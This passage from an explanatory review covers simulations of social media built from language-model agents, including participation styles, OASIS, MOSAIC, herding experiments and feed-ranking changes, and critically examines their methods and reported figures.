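| | Interest-based feed | Random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chains | 3,619 | 4,178 |
| Average length | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Share ending at length 2 | 64.8% | 52.0% |
| Share of length 3 to 5 | 33.8% | 45.4% |
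| Longest chain | 10 | 9 |

La Gatta and colleagues explain the difference by topic. An interest-based feed shows posts about religion mostly to agents interested in religion, so a post gets many reshares among them but rarely reaches anyone else. A random feed also shows posts to agents with other interests, which gives reshare chains more chances to continue. The averages leave out posts that nobody reshared. Length also measures only depth, so if a hundred agents reshare a post directly from its author, no chain is longer than 2 even though the post has reached many feeds.

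The random feed also produced more chains. In Ferraro and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, random feeds cut resharing from half of all actions to about a twelfth. The styles may explain the reversal. The prompt tells Content Amplifiers that frequent resharing is their "main task", so they have a reason to reshare posts whether or not the posts interest them. If so, adding styles made resharing less sensitive to the feed, which is a drawback for researchers studying feeds.

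Content Amplifiers, Balanced Participants and Occasional Sharers together made over 90% of the reshares. This follows almost directly from the prompts, since Silent Observers and Occasional Engagers were instructed not to reshare and Proactive Contributors were instructed to avoid it. The shift in activity over time was less predictable. By round 19, agents were responding to reshares more often than to original posts, but they were still writing original posts.

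### The comparison with Twitter users

La Gatta and colleagues then tested the styles on data from real people. They started with a collection of tweets about the 2020 election and selected the user with the most connections, plus 1,000 accounts within two steps of that user. A language model wrote a persona for each user based on their posts. The simulated platform started with the real follow network and ran for 25 rounds.

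To choose styles, La Gatta and colleagues calculated what share of each user's behaviour was posting, resharing, interacting or inactivity. An algorithm grouped users with similar shares into seven clusters, and they matched each cluster to a style. The cluster with the most resharing, for example, became the Content Amplifiers. They classified 423 users as Occasional Sharers, 279 as Silent Observers, 251 as Content Amplifiers, 21 as Balanced Participants, 13 as Occasional Engagers, 11 as Interactive Enthusiasts and 3 as Proactive Contributors.

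The simulated agents' mix of actions closely resembled that of the real users with the same style. Much of this match follows from the design. For example, the researchers put users who reshared a lot into a resharing group, then told their agents to reshare a lot. The comparison is a useful test of whether the model follows its instructions, but it could hardly have shown that the styles misrepresent the users.

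Comparing network positions only partly avoids this circularity. La Gatta and colleagues measured each account's out-degree, the number of times it reshared other accounts' posts or, in a separate network, liked, disliked or commented on them. Among both people and agents, Content Amplifiers ranked highest for reshares and Interactive Enthusiasts for likes and comments. Every agent in the simulation had 25 turns, so its out-degree is essentially its share of reshares multiplied by 25. For the Twitter users, out-degree also depends on their total number of actions, which the four shares don't include. The agreement therefore adds a little information, but a very different ranking was unlikely.

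In-degree, the number of times others reshare an account's posts, would have been a fairer test because no prompt tells an agent whose posts to reshare. Popularity has to come from the feed, the follow network and the model's tendencies. The lengths of reshare chains would also have been informative. La Gatta and colleagues measured both in their synthetic population, where Balanced Participants attracted the most reshares, but did not compare either with the Twitter data. Proactive Contributors made up one in seven agents in the main experiment but only three of the 1,001 Twitter users, so the chain lengths come from a platform with a far larger share of dedicated posters than the real community had.

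Lurkers are hard to include in any such check. An account appears in this network only if it responded to somebody or somebody responded to it, so people who only read are missing. The real users behind the Silent Observers are therefore the least active of the visible accounts. Similarly, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which describes a simulated technology forum, acknowledges that its settings for reading and searching are rough guesses because the data record only contributions.

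### What it means for an agent to choose

In each round, La Gatta and colleagues' program sends the model the persona, the style, the activity report, a feed and a list of actions. The model returns a choice, a reason and, where needed, text. If it picks a post that does not exist, the program prompts it again. The agent's choice is thus limited to one action from a fixed list, which includes doing nothing, and its instructions describe what it usually picks.

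La Gatta and colleagues stress that the instructions in agents' prompts set tendencies, not rules, and point to agents that departed from them. Occasional Engagers published original posts in 0.77% of turns despite an instruction not to. Content Amplifiers were inactive in 1.6% of turns and Interactive Enthusiasts in 10.5%, although their prompts don't mention inactivity. The researchers see these departures as responses to context, like those of real people.

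Part of the explanation may simply be that no posts existed in the first round, so every agent had to post or do nothing. The Occasional Engagers' posting rate of 0.77% over 25 turns is about 0.19 posts each, which would result if one in five posted in the first round and none posted again. The Content Amplifiers' inactivity, about 0.4 turns each, could also come from the first round. The Interactive Enthusiasts were inactive for about 2.6 turns each, which is too many for the first round to explain. But the program also sampled the model's answers with some randomness, so an occasional unusual choice may be due to chance.

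The menu of actions strongly affects how passive agents seem. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a platform resembling the Chinese site Weibo with 558 agents that could read, like, repost or quote, but not write original posts. Without participation styles, reading made up between 73% and 98% of actions, whereas the Llama 3 agents without styles had almost never chosen inactivity. The two experiments used different models, so the menu may not be the whole cause, but "read" describes a normal thing to do on a social media site, unlike "remain inactive".

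Peng and colleagues also varied what the prompt described as typical behaviour. Without any such description, reposts stayed below 0.2% of actions. When the prompt stated that about 90% of users who pass content on do so by reposting and 10% by quoting, reposts rose to between 1.6% and 5.5%. When the prompt described liking as the norm, likes rose from between 4.1% and 9.5% of actions to between 14.5% and 24.8%. The agents did not copy the stated proportions, but a sentence about other users changed their behaviour severalfold. Peng and colleagues conclude that a prompt without such a sentence is not a neutral baseline, because the model has its own defaults.

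Other programs narrow the choice further. In the forum simulation in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, an agent chooses between doing nothing and two actions drawn at random from a list of five, with more common actions more likely to be drawn. An agent cannot comment unless commenting is drawn, so the draw determines much of what agents do. *PsyMemBehav* (2026), a paper on predicting how particular users behave, describes a prompt in which the only options are commenting, liking and reposting. This suits predictions about people who are known to have responded, but it rules out lurking.

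The limit on actions per turn can also affect the results. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel et al., 2026) compared a chronological feed with algorithmic ones in a simulated mayoral election. Each active agent could at first take up to 12 actions per round. Agents came close to this limit under every feed, so the feeds seemed to make no difference. With a limit of 20, agents averaged 16.9 actions under one algorithmic feed and 15.6 under the chronological one, a significant difference. But the feed held only ten posts, and few people would take more than 16 actions on so few posts.

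Sarangi and colleagues then prompted the agents to behave more realistically. The strongest version of the prompt, which made the model reason before acting, cut activity to about two actions per round. Agents also shifted from posting towards liking and replying, and the differences between the feeds shrank or disappeared, though they held up better with a larger model. Correcting for excessive activity can therefore change the result that the simulation is meant to measure.

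### Activity scores

Instead of describing an agent's activity in words, a researcher can give it a number and let the program decide when the agent is present. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MIDSim*, do this in a simulator of how news spreads. For a user with x past interactions or posts, the activity score is

activity = Norm(log(1 + x))

where Norm rescales the results to a common range. The logarithm compresses large differences. If Norm divides by the largest value, users with 9, 99 and 9,999 past interactions get scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The busiest of the three has over a thousand times as many interactions as the quietest but only four times the score. The program converts the score into a chance of being online at each step, and only online agents see posts or act on them.

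A score of this kind is easy to inspect and change, much like the threshold in a bounded-confidence model, and the program need not call the language model for agents that are offline. The score controls only how often an agent takes part. The language model still chooses the action, so a score cannot by itself turn a habitual poster into a resharer. A participation style is meant to control both the frequency and the kind of action, but the table above suggests that it controls the kind much better.

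Liu and colleagues tested MIDSim on real posts about a leak of reviewers' identities at a machine-learning conference. Its estimates of how many times people shared or commented on the news were off by about 2% to 7%, far less than those of older models of how information spreads. It is hard to judge the activity score from this result, because the ablations removed or replaced the feeds but kept the score. The researchers also set the chance of seeing a followed account's posts at 5.5% for Twitter and 100% for the two Chinese platforms, and settings like these could explain part of the accuracy.

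MIDSim's simulated population consisted of users involved in the real event, so it did not have to predict who would join in. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) argues against this general approach. In real online events, accounts appear, vanish and return, and later participants may not belong to the starting population, so a simulation should have to predict who takes part at each step. *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) partly does this with a Hawkes process driven by both outside events and other agents' posts. OASIS also schedules its agents in code.

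### Rewards and coaching

*Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) gives agents goals instead of tendencies. Thirty agents running on GPT-4o mini discussed climate change for 15 rounds. After an opening round in which everyone had to post, each agent planned three actions per round, choosing from posting, commenting, sending a direct message and doing nothing. After every round the program calculated rewards for five motives: social interaction, information seeking, self-presentation, coordination and emotional support. It added these rewards to the agent's next prompt but did not use them to retrain the model. In some runs, a second coaching prompt turned the agent's weakest rewards into three to five short tips about whom to address, on what topic and in what tone.

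The formulas determine which behaviour pays. For self-presentation, the reward is

reward = (1 − β) × posts / actions + β × feedback

where β sets the balance between posting and being liked. Feedback is 0.5 when likes and dislikes cancel out or nobody votes, and it rises with the average number of net likes per post relative to the number of other agents. Suppose β is 0.5. An agent that uses two of its three actions to post and collects four net likes has a feedback score of about 0.53 and a reward of 0.60. An agent that posts three times and gets no votes has a feedback score of 0.5 and a reward of 0.75. An agent that does nothing gets 0.25. This reward therefore favours the constant posting that participation styles are meant to prevent, and it penalises lurking.

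The information-seeking reward measures how new and varied the topics in an agent's feed are, which depends mostly on what other agents write. Schneider and colleagues found this reward the easiest to raise and attribute this mainly to exposure to new content. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything. Rewards that required a response from other agents, such as those for social interaction and coordination, were harder to raise.

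Scores generally rose over the 15 rounds both with and without the coach. Coaching sped up early gains for some motives but improved late results only for coordination and emotional support. Several measures of the resulting network of ties fell near the range of real networks, though the results depended on how strong a tie had to be to count. Schneider and colleagues call the overall gains modest. They did not compare the mix of posts, comments, messages and inactivity with that of real users, so the experiment cannot show whether rewards produce more realistic participation than styles or scores do.

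## Likes, dislikes and reposts at scale

When a feed ranks posts by likes, a language model's habits, such as liking whatever others have liked, can reinforce themselves. Researchers still use OASIS, a 2024 simulator that imitates X or Reddit, to study such effects. Peng and colleagues built their 2026 Weibo experiment on it, and a study of news exposure uses it too.

### How OASIS works

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the program into five parts. The environment server is a database of users, posts, comments, likes and follows, with a log of every agent's actions. The recommender fills each agent's feed. The agent module stores each agent's memory and asks the language model for an action and a reason. The time engine decides which agents are active, and the inference system spreads their requests over many graphics processors.

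In the X version, part of the feed comes from followed accounts, ranked by likes. The rest comes from strangers, whose posts compete on a score:

score = recency × follower factor × similarity

Recency starts at 1 and falls as the post ages. The follower factor is 1 for authors with fewer than 1,000 followers and 2 for an author with a million. Similarity measures how close the post is in meaning to the agent's profile and recent posts.

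The full menu has 21 actions. Besides posting, commenting, reposting and following, agents can like or dislike posts and comments, undo those reactions, mute accounts, search, look up trends or do nothing. The entry for doing nothing begins "Most of the time, you just don't feel like reposting or liking", which pushes agents towards passivity. As in *DynamiX*, the entry for unfollowing includes no reasons, while the entry for muting includes hate, dislike and disagreement, which may steer an annoyed agent towards muting. Each experiment uses only part of the menu.

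The time engine gives each agent 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day, and uses them every three simulated minutes to choose at random which agents get a turn. Where Yang and colleagues had a real user's history, they calculated each probability by dividing the user's activity in that hour by that of the busiest user in the same hour. If Ana posted twice between 8 and 9 pm and the busiest user posted eight times, Ana has a 25% chance of a turn at each of the hour's 20 steps. The busiest user in any hour gets a turn at every step, whether the hour is 4 am or 8 pm. The calculation therefore preserves differences between users better than it preserves changes in the population's activity over the day.

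### Simulated and real cascades

The first experiment tested whether posts spread as they had on Twitter. Yang and colleagues took 198 posts from two rumour-detection datasets that record who reposted each post and when. They simulated the first 150 minutes of each post's spread with 100 to 700 agents running on Llama 3 8B. The agents had the real users' profiles, follows and earlier posts, and could like, repost, follow or do nothing.

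Yang and colleagues compared simulated and real repost cascades on three measures. Scale is the number of users who take part, depth is the length of the longest repost chain, and maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. If 40 users repost directly from the author and five more repost from one of them, the depth is 2 and the maximum breadth is 40. The average error was about 30% of the real cascade's final value, so for a post that reached 200 users, the simulated curve was typically off by about 60. Scale and breadth showed no consistent bias, but the simulated cascades were clearly shallower than the real ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their simple recommender and to user profiles that lacked detail.

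The agents represented users in the repost records, so the simulation, like MIDSim, did not have to predict who would take part. In ablations on 28 of the posts, removing the recommender made most cascades die out early, except in fan groups whose members already followed one another. Making every agent active at every step increased the error. Yang and colleagues also reran two cascades ten times each. The cascade without competing posts gave similar results each time, but only six of the ten runs stayed close together for the cascade with 33 competing posts.

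### Polarisation and population size

The second experiment studied group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way become more extreme after talking to each other. The agents, prompted to start with a conservative view, discussed whether Helen, a successful author of popular westerns, should risk her time on a more ambitious novel. Every ten steps, 196 agents modelled on real users with many followers answered a questionnaire, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was more extreme than the agent's first one.

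Over 80 steps, the agents' answers became more conservative, especially with a version of Llama 3 stripped of its safety training, which used phrases such as "always better". The drift is consistent with group polarisation, but comparing agents with their own earlier answers cannot show that reading other agents' posts caused it. A model that repeatedly has to defend an assigned view may use stronger wording over time even without reading those posts.

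Yang and colleagues tested the effect of population size by adding 10,000 or 100,000 generated agents to the same 196 agents. With 10,196 agents, the original 196 gave more varied answers, and GPT-4o mini rated them more helpful. With 100,196, the ratings rose again. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that size matters for simulating groups accurately. But GPT-4o mini used a checklist for comparing AI assistants, with points for politeness, clarity and completeness, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean the answers were more human.

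The largest run had a million generated agents and 196 core users. One core user posted four true news stories and four invented ones on similar topics, and over 60 steps the agents wrote more posts resembling the invented stories than the true ones. Ordinary agents had a 1% chance of a turn at each step, so about 55% of them never acted. Yang and colleagues counted a post as related to a story if the two shared enough distinctive words, so a rebuttal counted the same as an endorsement. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, had the same problem with a similarity measure, so they chose not to rank misinformation remedies.

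### The herd effect

The third experiment copies a well-known study of people. Over five months, researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a site similar to Reddit, according to MIT News. Some comments started with one positive vote, some with one negative vote, and the rest with none. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports that an initial positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. Comments that started with a negative vote drew more negative votes but also more positive ones, and their final ratings did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*.

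Yang and colleagues gave 3,600 agents 116,932 real Reddit comments on seven topics, along with posts that a language model wrote to go with them. Each comment started with one like, one dislike or neither. After 40 steps, comments that started with a like had scores close to those in a study of people. Comments that started with a dislike scored much lower than in that study, because agents tended to add dislikes or withhold likes, whereas people had compensated for the initial dislike. Yang and colleagues conclude that people think more critically than the agents.

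The agents also had fewer chances to compensate than this conclusion assumes. With a 10% chance of a turn and one post per turn, they read posts about 14,400 times in total, while the program published up to 8,000 posts. At that maximum, each post was read fewer than two times on average, so a comment that started at −1 had little opportunity to recover, whatever its readers thought of it.

A follow-up experiment tested populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents on false statements, such as one placing the Battle of France in Seattle. This time the initial like or dislike went to the post itself, and GPT-4o scored how strongly the comments disputed the statement. With 100 agents, scores did not differ by initial rating. With 10,000, comments on initially disliked posts expressed more disagreement than the others, and disagreement rose over time, which Yang and colleagues describe as a large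 group correcting itself.

The number of posts grew with the number of agents, so agents read each post about seven times at every population size. Larger runs did supply more data, with the smallest producing about 14 new comments per step across all three groups combined, too few to reveal a modest difference, and the largest producing 1,393.

Ranking may also have played a part. OASIS's Reddit version orders posts by this formula:

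hot score = log₁₀(max(|likes − dislikes|, 1)) + sign × seconds / 45,000

Here "seconds" is the time from December 2005 to posting, and "sign" is +1 if likes outnumber dislikes, −1 if dislikes outnumber likes and 0 if they are equal. For a post from 2024 the second term is about 13,000, so a single vote moves a new post's ranking value from 0 to about 13,000 or −13,000. If the program applied the formula as written, initially disliked posts soon dropped out of the feeds, and the three groups of posts differed in how many agents saw them as well as in their displayed scores.

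### MOSAIC and its human comparison

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller simulator modelled on X, used mainly to compare ways of moderating misinformation. An agent's feed holds up to 15 recent posts from accounts it follows and 10 from others, along with each post's like, comment and share counts. The agent can like, share, comment on, flag or ignore a post, or follow or unfollow its author, and it gives a short reason for each choice. Flags and high engagement move a post up the queue of a simulated fact-checker, another language model, which removes posts that it confidently judges false.

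Liu and colleagues compared the agents with 204 Americans. They surveyed the participants about their lives and opinions, then turned each person's answers into a persona for GPT-4o. The people and agents reacted to the same 30 posts, a tenth of which were false news.

| Reaction | Average difference per post | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | People gave 2.17 more | 0.19 |
| Comments | Agents wrote 1.87 more | 0.30 |
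| Shares | People made 0.80 more | 0.04 |

Liu and colleagues take this as support for the simulation's realism. A p-value of 0.19 means that a gap this large would be unsurprising if there were no true difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from about one more like by agents to about five more by people. To show that agents and people behave alike, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and then rule out anything larger. The gap in shares, the reaction that spreads posts, was statistically significant.

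An average also doesn't show which posts received the reactions. If people gave 20 likes to one post and none to another, and agents did the reverse, both groups would average ten likes per post. Comparing averages also doesn't test whether an agent reacted like the person it represented.

Liu and colleagues also compared 52 demographic subgroups and found a significant difference in at least one kind of reaction in 14 of them. With three tests per subgroup, chance alone would produce about seven such subgroups, so some of the 14 are probably real. Many subgroups were small, so the test could easily have missed differences in the other 38.

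In MOSAIC's main runs, which started with 50 agents, false news did not spread faster than true news, as it had in earlier studies of people and in OASIS's million-agent run. Without moderation, GPT-4o agents reacted about 0.77 times per true post and 0.24 times per false one, while DeepSeek-V3 agents reacted about 17.1 and 3.5 times. Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes commercial models less likely to engage with doubtful content. Agents using either model reacted more to true posts, but DeepSeek-V3 agents reacted about twenty times as often as GPT-4o agents on the same platform.

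### Stated reasons and actual popularity

Because MOSAIC's agents explain each action, Liu and colleagues could compare the explanations with what became popular. In a separate run, 161 agents reacted to 4,249 posts. The most common reason they gave was agreement for shares (46%), social connection for likes (34%) and the quality of the information for flags (49%).

Liu and colleagues found that engagement did not differ significantly by topic, although these reasons suggest that some topics or kinds of author should attract more reactions than others. The 50 most popular agents also did not differ significantly from the 50 least popular in age, gender, politics, hobbies or four other attributes. Popularity was still very unequal. On the fitted curve, the top agent received about 120 interactions and the fiftieth about 11. Liu and colleagues suspect that the feed caused this through preferential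 attachment, since it reserves space for followed accounts. They also suggest that agents may copy those who acted before them.

The mismatch does not prove that the stated reasons are false. If jazz fans like jazz posts and football fans like football posts, each agent's reason may be accurate while neither topic is more popular overall. Liu and colleagues also point to reasons that seem to contradict the action, such as positive reasons for unfollowing, but only five of the agents' actions were unfollows. Their stronger example is flagging, where agents gave positive reasons for 13.5% of 1,126 flags.

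Liu and colleagues report a power-law exponent of 0.60 for how engagement falls from the first-ranked agent to the fiftieth. They describe it as lower than the 1.5 to 2.5 of real networks, but exponents for real networks usually describe how many accounts have each level of popularity, so the two are not directly comparable. Converting 0.60 to that kind of exponent with the standard formula, 1 + 1/0.60, gives about 2.7, slightly above the real range.

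### What a visible count does

Peng and colleagues let like and reshare counts build up during their runs and analysed how agents responded. With the smallest feed (seven posts) and no statement about typical behaviour, their statistical model gives a reaction probability of about 6% for a post without earlier reactions and 86% for a post one unit higher on their logarithmic popularity scale. For posts without earlier reactions, the probability fell to 1.7% with a 33-post feed. Since the counts were not random, a post may have had a high count because agents tended to like its content, and the next agent would then have liked it even if the count were hidden. Muchnik and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the first vote at random.

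*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a different control, taken from the 2006 Music Lab experiment. There, people chose among 48 unknown songs in separate online "worlds", most of which showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. If a song succeeds in one world and fails in another, its quality cannot explain the difference.

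Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs. Each agent picked four by title, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it wished. For each of 13 models, one world hid the recommendation counts, eight showed them beside randomly ordered titles, and another eight showed them and ranked the titles by count. Recommendations in the world without counts measured each song's own appeal.

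Visible counts moved every model's recommendations away from that baseline. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as among Music Lab's participants when songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were ranked. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success in ranked lists better than its own appeal did. In the second half of the experiment, human choices moved back towards the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, but the agents' choices did not do so consistently.

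More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with ranked lists, while the small Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. OASIS's result may therefore be partly due to its use of Llama 3 8B, another small model. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the human comparison is loose, because Music Lab's participants listened to the songs, downloaded them and chose how many to try. Raising the agents' limit from four songs to twelve also reduced herding.

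Usman and Williamson tested a feed ranked by likes in a setting closer to social media. Twelve agents debated a platform policy for six rounds. In one condition, each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes. In the control condition, agents saw only the topic. Across seven open models, the feed made the final posts slightly more alike in wording, by 0.008 to 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, though similar wording does not necessarily mean similar opinions. In the four smaller models, agents with the feed were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to keep an opposing view, but one model accounted for most of this drop, and the result for three larger models was inconclusive. Because the control agents saw no posts, the experiment cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of reading other agents' posts. One of the changes Larooij and Törnberg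 tried on their platform, hiding the counts while keeping the posts, is a more direct test.

### Seeing the same post again

People tend to rate a claim as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Repetition can also make something seem more likeable or important without specifically affecting belief, which they call the mere exposure effect. Reposts constantly repeat claims, so the results of a misinformation simulation depend on whether its agents share these biases.

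In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models scroll through five feeds of four tweets each, commenting, resharing or passing. One tweet appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that tweet's claim and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The table shows how much higher or lower the repeated claims scored, across about 336,000 ratings.

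| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues see an illusory truth effect in Gemma, where repeating claims raised truth ratings most, and a mere exposure effect in Qwen, where it raised ratings of importance more than of truth. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, and it rated repeated claims less interesting. Llama rated them slightly truer but lower on every other measure. These results suggest that reposting a rumour could make it more credible to Qwen agents but not to GPT-5 nano agents.

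Bouleimen and colleagues suggest Gemma as the most realistic choice for simulating misinformation. The evidence for this is weak, because Gemma's ratings for importance and sentiment also rose by more than half a point, and the study had no human participants reading the same feeds. The experiment compared five exposures with none, so it cannot show whether the effect builds with each exposure or appears after the first. All five copies of the tweet were still in the model's context when it gave its ratings, whereas a person would rely on memory.

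Differences between the feeds in which claims appeared explained 25.3% of the variation in scores, and differences between the claims themselves explained 24.3%. Repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together explained only 6.4%. Rerunning an identical feed gave nearly identical ratings, even at a setting meant to make the model's answers more random. Repeating a simulation with the same posts can therefore make a result look stable when different surrounding posts would have changed it.

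## A minimal platform that produced echo chambers and elites

The herding experiments measured how agents respond to posts that are already popular. On a real platform, these responses also change who follows whom, and the new ties change what people see next. Larooij and Törnberg built a minimal platform to study this cycle. Its agents could only post, repost and follow, yet they formed politically separate communities and a small elite that had most of the followers.

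### A forerunner with fixed ties

Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, had already compared three feeds on a platform where agents could not change whom they followed. They modelled 500 agents on Twitter users who had answered the 2020 American National Election Study (ANES), a large survey of US voters, and used GPT-3.5 to simulate about one day in July 2020. Each agent followed 30 others and was more likely to follow those with similar politics. Most agents belonged to no party and never discussed politics online. For those who never discussed politics online, the program left political attributes out of the persona.

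Agents shared news stories with a comment, then liked or commented on each other's posts. The first feed ranked posts from followed accounts by likes and comments. The second ranked everyone's posts the same way. The third, a "bridging" feed, ranked posts by likes from agents whose party opposed the author's.

| Feed | Toxicity score | E–I index, comments | E–I index, likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.97 |
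| All accounts | 0.13 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
| Bridging | 0.07 | +0.33 | −0.18 |

With the bridging feed, about two-thirds of comments crossed party lines, compared with 15% for the second feed and under 6% for the first. The second feed also raised toxicity, as scored by an automated text tool, by almost half. Törnberg and colleagues found that agents responded to upsetting posts from the other side, and that each response moved the post up the ranking.

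They called these results preliminary. Their results table gives one value per feed with no measure of variation between runs, and only about 30% of agents had liked or commented by the end of the simulated day. The bridging rule also selects posts that opponents have already liked, which by itself produces some increase in cross-party likes.

### One way to gain a follower

Larooij and Törnberg let the agents' choices form the follow network. They again drew 500 personas from the ANES, covering age, gender, income, education, party, ideology, religion and interests. A language model added an occupation and hobbies to each persona and wrote a short biography that other agents could see. GPT-4o mini played the agents for 10,000 steps. One randomly chosen agent acted at each step, so each agent got about 20 turns. The main results are averages over five runs.

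Each agent sees ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five widely reposted ones from accounts it doesn't follow. The agent can repost one of these posts or write its own about one of ten headlines drawn at random from 210,000 news items.

Agents can follow someone new only after reposting one of that person's posts. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), which reused the platform, describes this step in detail. After a repost, the program shows the agent the biography and follower count of the post's author and asks whether the agent wants to follow that author. Agents that only write or like posts get no such offer, and agents cannot unfollow anyone.

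These rules allow a simple check on the size of the network. Agents reposted in 52.5% of their actions and accepted 73.6% of the offers to follow. Over a whole run this gives

10,000 × 0.525 × 0.736 ≈ 3,864 new ties, or 3,864 / 500 ≈ 7.7 followers per agent.

The reported average is 6.9, so about one in nine expected ties is missing. The same calculation predicts too many followers for each of the six altered versions of the platform, where 8% to 13% of the expected ties are missing. A gap this regular suggests a rule in the program or in the counting, and three causes would fit. Some offers may be to follow accounts that the agent already follows, so accepting them adds no tie. The program may skip these offers, which would make offers rarer than reposts. Or the published shares may leave out turns in which the agent did nothing, an option that Michailidis and colleagues include in their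 description of the platform. The shares of reposting and posting add up to 100%, so either agents acted on every turn or the table omits the turns when they did nothing.

The two rates also show how much exposure a popular account needs. If every feed is full, a run displays 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 posts. Each display leads to a repost about 5% of the time and to a new follower about 4% of the time. An average agent's posts appear in feeds about 200 times, which gives it the seven or eight followers calculated above. The most popular agent had 203.4 followers on average across runs. At the same rate, it would need more than 5,000 displays to gain that many, about 26 times the average agent's share. Either the platform showed its posts far more often, or its posts were far more persuasive, or both.

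### The baseline network

The follow network divided by party. The E–I index averaged −0.84, so only about 8% of ties among Democrats and Republicans crossed party lines. An algorithm that grouped accounts using only the pattern of ties found clusters that closely matched party affiliation.

Followers were also unevenly distributed, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83. The top 10% of agents held 75% to 80% of all follows. Since agents had 6.9 followers on average, this works out to an average of more than 50 for the top tenth and fewer than two for the rest. Reposts were even more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.94. The top 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts, and most posts received none.

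Some of this inequality would appear even if agents reposted and followed at random. Because there was barely more than one repost per post, random reposting would give a coefficient of about 0.50. Follows were more common, so random following would give about 0.21. Both observed values are far higher. Differences in activity cannot explain the excess, because every agent had the same chance of a turn at each step and wrote about nine or ten posts.

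Larooij and Törnberg's third finding concerns what the sociologist Christopher Bail has called the "social media prism", the tendency of platforms to make politics look more extreme by giving partisan users more attention. The researchers measured partisanship with survey questions that asked people to rate each party from 0 to 100. Somebody who gives one party 90 and the other 10 has a partisanship of 0.80, whichever party they prefer. Partisanship had a correlation of 0.11 with number of followers and 0.09 with reposts, both of which Larooij and Törnberg describe as relatively weak. A correlation of 0.11 means that partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

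In one of the five runs, the E–I index was −0.74, compared with −0.84 to −0.89 in the other four, and the correlation between partisanship and followers was 0.01, compared with 0.12 to 0.14. The Gini coefficients hardly varied across runs. Larooij and Törnberg found the same qualitative patterns when they repeated the baseline with a Llama model and with DeepSeek-R1.

### Six changes to the platform

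Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes that other researchers had proposed, each in five runs. Four changes alter how the program chooses the five posts by strangers. The other two hide information from agents.

| Version | Actions that are reposts | Follow offers accepted | Average followers | Most followers | Most reposts of one post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5% | 73.6% | 6.9 | 203.4 | 243.2 |
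| Chronological | 53.9% | 69.5% | 6.9 | 56 | 57.2 |
| Fewer popular posts | 55.2% | 74.2% | 7.4 | 132.2 | 121.4 |
| More posts by opponents | 51.6% | 77.1% | 6.9 | 188.0 | 181.2 |
| Bridging | 51.4% | 64.3% | 5.9 | 168.2 | 180.4 |
| Hidden counts | 58.6% | 81.5% | 8.4 | 189.8 | 169.4 |
| Hidden biographies | 49.6% | 68.5% | 6.1 | 192.4 | 199.6 |

The **chronological** version showed strangers' posts newest first, regardless of how many reposts they had. It had the largest effect on inequality. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, which in each case removed about half of the inequality beyond what random choice would produce. The average number of followers did not change, but the most popular agent had 56 followers instead of 203.4. The party divide stayed as deep as before, and the correlation between partisanship and attention grew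 stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when surrounding posts are neutral.

The stronger correlation has another possible explanation. A correlation depends on the average advantage of partisan accounts and on how widely follower counts vary for other reasons:

correlation = extra followers per unit of partisanship × (spread of partisanship / spread of follower counts)

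In the baseline, the feed turned small early leads into very large ones, so follower counts varied enormously for reasons unrelated to politics. The chronological feed removed much of that variation. If the spread of follower counts halves and partisan accounts keep the same advantage, the correlation doubles. The chronological feed may therefore have made an existing advantage easier to detect without making extreme accounts more popular. Reporting the slope (the number of extra followers per unit of partisanship) would distinguish the two explanations.

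The version with **fewer popular posts** reversed the baseline rule by favouring strangers' posts with few reposts. It reduced inequality, though less than the chronological feed did, and had no measurable effect on the party divide or on the link between partisanship and attention.

**More posts by opponents.** The program favoured posts by strangers with opposing politics, more strongly the further apart the two agents were. This change had little effect on any of the outcomes. Agents still engaged mainly with posts from their own side, which Larooij and Törnberg compare to studies in which exposure to opponents did not bring people together.

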